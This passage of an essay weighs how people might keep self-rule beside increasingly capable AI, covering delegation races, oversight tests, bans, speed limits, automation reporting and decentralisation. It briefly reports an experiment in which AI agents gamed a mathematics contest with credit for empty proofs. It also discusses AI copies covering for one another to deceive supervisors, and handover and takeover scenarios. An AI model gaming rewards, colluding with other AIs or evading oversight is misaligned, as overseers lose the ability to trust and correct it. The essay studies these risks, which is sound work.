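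Competition between AI suppliers may be the weakest protection against disempowerment. One expert surveyed by Saeri and colleagues imagined people handing more and more key decisions to the same AI tools, owned by the two leading companies. Users could switch between the companies, but both would gain influence over them. Competition helps people choose a product, but it does much less for people who want a decision to stay in human hands if every supplier is selling tools to automate it.

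### Early signs

People could look for several signs of disempowerment now, though each has an innocent explanation or could miss the problem.

| Sign | What it might mean | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| People do worse when the system is off | Fewer people can check it | They may no longer need the skill, or a familiar test may hide the loss |
| Officials overrule the system less often | They have stopped looking | The system may have improved |
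| Fewer people appeal | They think it is hopeless | They may be satisfied |
| Going back would cost more each year | The arrangement is becoming permanent | This happened with electricity too |
| A few companies supply most systems | People have less choice | Many brands may use one model, and a single well-regulated supplier may be safe |
| Governments get less of their revenue from wages | Workers have less leverage | Norway has lived partly on oil and stayed democratic |
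| Laws become longer and more complex | Citizens can't follow them without AI | Laws grew longer before AI, and a short law can have effects nobody understands |

Surprise tests can make some of these signs more reliable. The FAA warns that pilots know many of the required exercises in advance, so their performance may not show their true skill. It suggests less predictable tasks, such as flying by hand from 20 miles out to a landing without the usual guidance. A ministry could plant known errors in an AI's recommendations and count how many its officials catch. Airport security services already do this by adding images of fake weapons to X-rays of luggage. If officials overrule the AI less often but still catch the planted errors, the system has probably improved, but if they miss the errors, they may have stopped checking.

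Appeal statistics are harder to interpret, because a high success rate may show that appeals work or that the system makes many mistakes. With Robodebt it showed both, and the scheme continued anyway. It would help to record how often a successful appeal led the department to change its rules.

Public trust could be the most misleading sign. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a "legitimacy paradox" in which a decision by an AI with a known goal looks more objective than an official's personal judgement, and looks most impressive in fields too complex for people to verify it. People may therefore trust an AI most where they are least able to check it. But trust may also rise because the system deserves it, so interpreting a survey of trust would also require tests with planted errors.

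*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control* warns that people may not notice small losses of control until they have already given up their authority. It suggests following the same systems for years and using forecasting methods to spot a decline early. Somebody independent has to collect the figures, because an operator that wants to keep its system has a reason to hide bad ones, as the ombudsman's investigation of Robodebt showed. Independent monitoring may become harder, because *Policy myopia* argues that as people lose economic power, they will fund fewer independent newspapers, universities and research institutes. A shortage of people able to detect disempowerment could therefore be evidence of it, although newspapers were losing money long before AI could write.

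## Can people keep self-rule beside more capable machines?

People who can still overrule and replace their machines may find it harder to do so every year, because those who let machines decide more gain an advantage over those who don't, and because supervisors understand less of what the machines are doing as the machines improve.

### The delegation race

Suppose two haulage firms start out the same size. Managers at one approve every important decision, while the other lets AI decide. Because the second firm never waits for a manager, it gains 10% on its rival each year. It will be 2.6 times as large as the first after ten years and 6.7 times as large after twenty. By then it carries most of the country's freight, so AI can end up in charge of most haulage without anyone persuading the first firm's managers that it should be.

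In the post that Mowshowitz quotes, the OpenAI employee "roon" calls siding with the machine future "the single most important predictor of success" of the last few decades. That probably exaggerates the link, but a weaker one would still be enough to keep the race going.

Delegating more does not always help. Frontier's *AI Is Starting to Build Its Successor. Who Gets to Say Wait?* (2026) describes an experiment in which Google DeepMind researchers put a hundred AI agents into a simulated mathematics conference. One agent found a way to get credit for proofs that proved nothing, and others copied it. Some agents reported the cheating, and one sent the organisers a technical report with a fix. The contest collapsed about half an hour after the first agent found the trick, and the humans read the complaints only afterwards. A firm that worked like this would have lost money, so a rival with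 careful managers might have beaten it. But those managers would have had to act quickly, since checking the complaints hourly could have been too late.

A government can also stop the race among its own firms by setting one rule for all of them, as it does with working hours, but it cannot impose such a rule on other countries.

### A minister and her officials

People already have some experience of supervising those who know more than they do. The sociologist Max Weber wrote that a political leader facing trained officials is like a dilettante facing experts, but ministers often get their way.

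Suppose a transport minister, formerly a schoolteacher, wants to reopen an old road, and her chief engineer tells her that its bridge is unsafe. She can't follow his calculations, but she can ask a university engineer to check them, and she can replace her chief engineer if he has misled her. He knows that a colleague might tell a newspaper if he lies. He also has to live in the country he helps to run.

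| What keeps the minister in charge | With human officials | With AI officials |
|---|---|---|
| Rival advice | Outside engineers can check the claim | Fails if all the advisers share the same faults |
| Dismissal | Other people can do the job | Fails if only one supplier's AI can |
| Shared interests | Officials use the same roads and hospitals | Fails, unless good alignment replaces it |
| Need for accomplices | Deceiving her takes several people, and one may talk | Fails if copies of the AI cover for one another |
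| Time | A plan takes weeks to write, so she can keep up | Fails unless people slow the machines down |
| Visible results | Anyone can see whether the road is open | Survives for roads, but not for work that is hard to judge |
| Legal authority | Police and staff obey her, not the engineer | Survives while the people or machines that enforce the law obey her |

How much rival advice helps can depend on details such as whether the advisers make the same mistakes. If a minister asks three engineers to check a bridge, each has a one-in-ten chance of missing a fault, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that all three miss it is one in a thousand. If the minister instead consults three equally accurate copies of one AI, which tend to miss the same things, the chance may be close to one in ten.

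Human officials often outmanoeuvre their ministers, as in the 1980s BBC comedy *Yes Minister*. But an official who wins an argument about a road does not usually end up running the country, because he still needs his colleagues, his salary and the law. People could recreate some of these checks for AI, for example by paying for independent advisers or requiring machines to wait before acting. But they can't give an AI the personal stake in society that an official has when his child attends the local school.

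### The belief that nobody can stop it

Many people in the AI industry think humans will lose control whatever they do. Dean Ball argues against them in *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), an essay on OpenAI's website that gives his own views, not the company's. He adapted it from a Harvard lecture, which The Harvard Crimson covered in *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026).

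Ball says researchers largely agree that AI will surpass human abilities, will then be better suited than people to run companies and governments, and so will end up running them. He says people share this view because they feel it is inevitable, not because they think it is good. Teslo, quoted by Mowshowitz, has met the same feeling in San Francisco, where she says some people want an external force to stop them because they feel unable to stop on their own. They are describing a problem of competition, and governments exist partly to solve such problems.

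Ball's main evidence against inevitability is that machines have displaced people slowly. He thinks someone with the consensus view of five or ten years ago, if told what AI can do today, would have predicted far more unemployment and disempowerment than has occurred. This is a good reason to doubt that control passes automatically to whatever is most capable. It is a weaker guide to the future, because in the model by Kulveit and colleagues, workers do well until shortly before their wages collapse.

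He also complains that the industry has no "positive vision for our institutional future", and he wants people to use AI to extend their own abilities instead of surrendering control to it. Governments may have little time to develop such a vision. Ball's essay opens with critical security flaws that AI systems had just found in the internet's core infrastructure. He expects emergencies like this to overlap, so that officials make much of their AI policy in a hurry.

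Ball concedes that if autonomous AI companies begin to beat companies run by people, "many foundational tenets of liberalism may well have to go out the window". His hopes therefore depend on companies run by people staying competitive, and he has not shown that they will.

### Not building superintelligence

The most direct proposal is not to build the more capable machines. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, organised a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*, Max Tegmark, an MIT professor and the institute's president, defends the ban in a debate with Ball, who opposes it.

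Governments could enforce a ban by controlling hardware. Training the most capable models takes enormous numbers of specialised chips, which few companies can make, and the data centres that hold them are hard to hide. The main weakness is that every country able to build superintelligence would have to comply, even while suspecting the others of cheating. Better training methods would also make the ban harder to enforce, because they would need fewer chips. And governments may have little time to agree on a ban, since Teslo heard people in San Francisco say that self-improving AI could be months away.

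Ball told 80,000 Hours that trying to control AI too early could lock in a bad outcome. An authority that could inspect every data centre in the world would indeed have great power. He also suggested, half seriously, that people lost control of technology 50,000 years ago. But governments have stopped some technologies. Many countries ban human cloning, and an international treaty forbids laser weapons designed to blind people, though neither technology was nearly as profitable as AI.

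The statement's two conditions would not protect self-rule by themselves. Scientists could judge a machine safe and voters could welcome it, yet their grandchildren might be unable to take back control. Someone who cares about self-rule would also want people to be able to reverse the decision later.

### Limiting the pace

A speed limit would let people keep improving AI, but slowly enough for supervisors and lawmakers to keep up. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". OpenAI announced on the same day that its AI agents were doing 3.1 days of work for every day of human work (The AI Downside, *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Calls Its AI 'An Alien Mind'*, 2026).

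The computer scientist Boaz Barak hopes that technical oversight can keep people in control, with the help of trustworthy AI systems that stay ahead of untrustworthy ones. According to Mowshowitz, this would require a cap on the rate of progress, and Barak does not know a good way to set or enforce one.

Even choosing what to limit is hard. Inspectors can count chips, but if researchers needed half as much computing each year to get the same result, a fixed number of chips would achieve about a thousand times as much after ten years. A limit on what AI can do would be closer to the concern, but a company may have to build a system to find out that it exceeds the limit. If governments limited only what companies release, the companies could still use stronger models themselves.

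### Reporting how much work AI does

Any cap requires somebody to know how fast AI is advancing. Apollo Research, an organisation that studies whether AI systems deceive people, warns that AI companies are handing more of their own work to AI. It wants governments to get prompt reports on how much of this work the companies have automated. The companies can hardly dismiss the concern, since leading developers had already acknowledged the risk of AI carrying out AI research by itself, according to *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025).

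Reports on how much AI research is automated could give an earlier warning than safety tests. Apollo Research says in its *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) that tests of current models "cannot tell us what the next generation of models will do". A rising share of automation would at least show that the next generation was likely to arrive sooner, with fewer people involved in making it.

Some companies already publish figures, but they are difficult to compare. Hobbhahn (2026) writes in *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate* that Claude leads 26% of Anthropic's internal research and development, up from under 1% in February. OpenAI's figure of 3.1 days implies that agents account for about three-quarters of the days worked there. These figures measure different things, because agents can do most of the work on a project that a person leads. A company free to choose the measure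 could make its work look mostly human or mostly automated, so a useful law would have to define the measure.

The main weakness is that a report can't by itself stop a company from automating further. It would help only if some authority had already decided what level of automation was too high and could act before the company passed it. Published figures might also make the race worse by showing each company how far its rivals had gone.

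### Reserving decisions to people

Some laws already require a human decision. With some exceptions, EU data protection law lets people refuse decisions made by a machine alone that have legal or similarly serious effects on them. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. *Introducing Intelligence Age* (Ball, 2026) proposes a broader principle, that human institutions should keep "primacy in the direction of world affairs". When an AI takes a high-stakes action that affects bystanders' safety or property, Ball wants investigators to be able to trace it to a responsible person or an organisation under human control.

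The danger is that people approve decisions without thinking. An official who must approve 400 decisions in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each. Courts can help prevent this. In a 2023 case about Schufa, a German credit agency, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that an automated credit score is itself a decision if lenders rely on it heavily. A bank therefore can't avoid the law on automated decisions just by having an employee give the final approval.

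Ball himself doubts that legal guarantees are enough. He calls written limits on power "parchment barriers", James Madison's phrase, and shares Kulveit and colleagues' fear that such limits will do little to restrain rulers once they no longer need people's cooperation.

Reserving a few decisions for people might work better than reserving many. A parliament could keep decisions about war, the constitution and the machines' own powers, and spend months on each with several competing sources of advice. It would have to accept machines making most other decisions, and tolerate delays that could do great harm in a war.

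### Spreading AI among many holders

If many people and organisations control capable AI, none of them can easily rule the rest. Parekh (2026), in *AI: ‘Handoverism’. Who Decides?*, lists five possible answers to the question in his title: one AI, a few laboratories, one capital, two capitals, or billions of people. He prefers the last, and thinks of governing billions of AIs as an endless game with no final handover.

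This would restore two of the minister's supports, rival advice and the ability to change supplier, but it would also arm people who want to do harm. If a billion people had an AI that could design a deadly virus, and one in a million wanted to use it for that, there would be a thousand attempts.

Ball therefore rejects the most radical decentralisation. He prefers the approach of America's founders, who tried to set ambitious people and institutions against one another so that none could dominate. He thinks individuals should have broad access to AI, with narrow collective action against a few serious risks.

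Even if power were perfectly balanced among those who hold AI, they would still race to delegate decisions to it. Billions of people could own the world's AI between them without directing it, as millions now own shares in companies they have never tried to direct.

### Machines that leave people things to do

A superintelligence could also choose to do less than it can. Eliezer Yudkowsky explored this idea in his 2008 and 2009 essays on "fun theory", the study of what would make a very advanced future worth living in. In "Amputation of Destiny", he criticises Banks's Culture because its people live beside Minds so superior that humans are no longer the main characters in their own story. "Free to Optimize" suggests that a superintelligence might improve the general conditions of life and leave people to steer their own lives within them. It might abolish cancer, for example, but not choose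 anyone's career. This resembles the night watchman among Alexander's versions of handover, though it is meant to give people's efforts a point as well as keep them safe. Yudkowsky now campaigns for an international halt to superintelligence development, so he is not proposing that anyone build such a machine soon.

Anthropic has tried to give Claude a more modest kind of restraint. In the constitution it published in January 2026, which describes the character and values it wants Claude to have, Anthropic asks Claude to help people think for themselves and not to encourage reliance that they would reject on reflection. It also asks Claude to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately. In effect, these refusals are meant to replace the check provided by officials and soldiers who might once have refused an order. Anthropic also urges extreme caution about giving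 AI high-stakes power that people could not take back.

Russell wants a change in human culture to prevent enfeeblement, whereas these proposals rely mainly on the machine's character. This reliance is their main weakness, because people who keep their freedom only through a machine's restraint are like Pettit's slave with the kindly master. Competition also threatens these proposals, as it threatens any product that leaves some of the work to its users.

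People also may not value tasks that a machine has left for them on purpose. A father who lets his daughter win at chess has to hide it, or she will stop enjoying the game. But people still climb mountains that have a cable car to the top, so knowing that help is available doesn't have to spoil the effort. It would be harder to feel this way about self-government, because a council that decides badly harms people who never agreed to take part in the experiment.

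### Enhancing human minds

People could try to keep up with the machines instead of limiting them. Elon Musk has long argued for this, and his company Neuralink makes implants that let paralysed people control a computer by thought. Other advocates favour selecting embryos for intelligence. Ball would rather improve the tools than alter the person. According to The Harvard Crimson, he told his Harvard audience that a person could become "not a transhuman, but a man expanded".

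The main weakness of human enhancement is that it is slow. Children take about twenty years to grow up, while AI companies release better models several times a year. Implants could arrive sooner, but a faster connection to a computer would not necessarily make people think faster. Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister, neuroscientists at the California Institute of Technology, estimated in 2024 that human thought and behaviour proceed at only about 10 bits per second, even in skilled tasks such as typing. If the computer did most of the thinking, it would be unclear whether the person or the machine was making the decisions.

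Enhancement might still help even if it didn't close the gap. The minister only needed to recognise when to ask for another opinion, not to become an engineer. A few thousand people with greatly improved minds might check work that nobody can check today. Everyone else would then depend on them, which could make them a new ruling class.

### Is every alternative unstable?

Mowshowitz argued in December 2026 that, except for not building superintelligence, every alternative to handover is either worse or too unstable to last. He thinks most leaders of AI companies know that people don't want a handover, but have no better solution and talk vaguely about doing something democratic. He would welcome a better plan but has not found one.

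Much of the instability comes from the delegation race, and someone may also break any agreement that holds the race back.

The best reply is that a ban would tempt countries to cheat at least as much as a speed limit would, because a country that secretly built superintelligence while everyone else obeyed would gain an enormous advantage. If governments could make a ban work, they could probably make some of the weaker measures work too.

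Mowshowitz could answer that bans are easier to police, because inspectors would be looking for data centres run by other people. Inspectors who had to keep existing superintelligences within the powers the law gave them would be trying to catch something cleverer than themselves. This is a serious problem for legal limits, wide ownership and restrained machines, which all have to keep working after superintelligence arrives. It matters less for a speed limit or reports on automation, because both can start beforehand.

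Measures that would fail alone might also work in combination, just as several supports together keep the minister in charge of her engineers. Reports could make a speed limit enforceable, the limit could give parliaments time to decide which powers to reserve, and competing AI systems could help officials use those powers well. This would work only if the measures did not all fail for the same reason, and a fierce enough race between countries could undermine them all. Mowshowitz has therefore not shown that self-rule beside superintelligence is impossible, but his opponents have yet to describe a combination that would last, and even *AI 2040*, with its international agreement and ten-year delay, ends in a handover.
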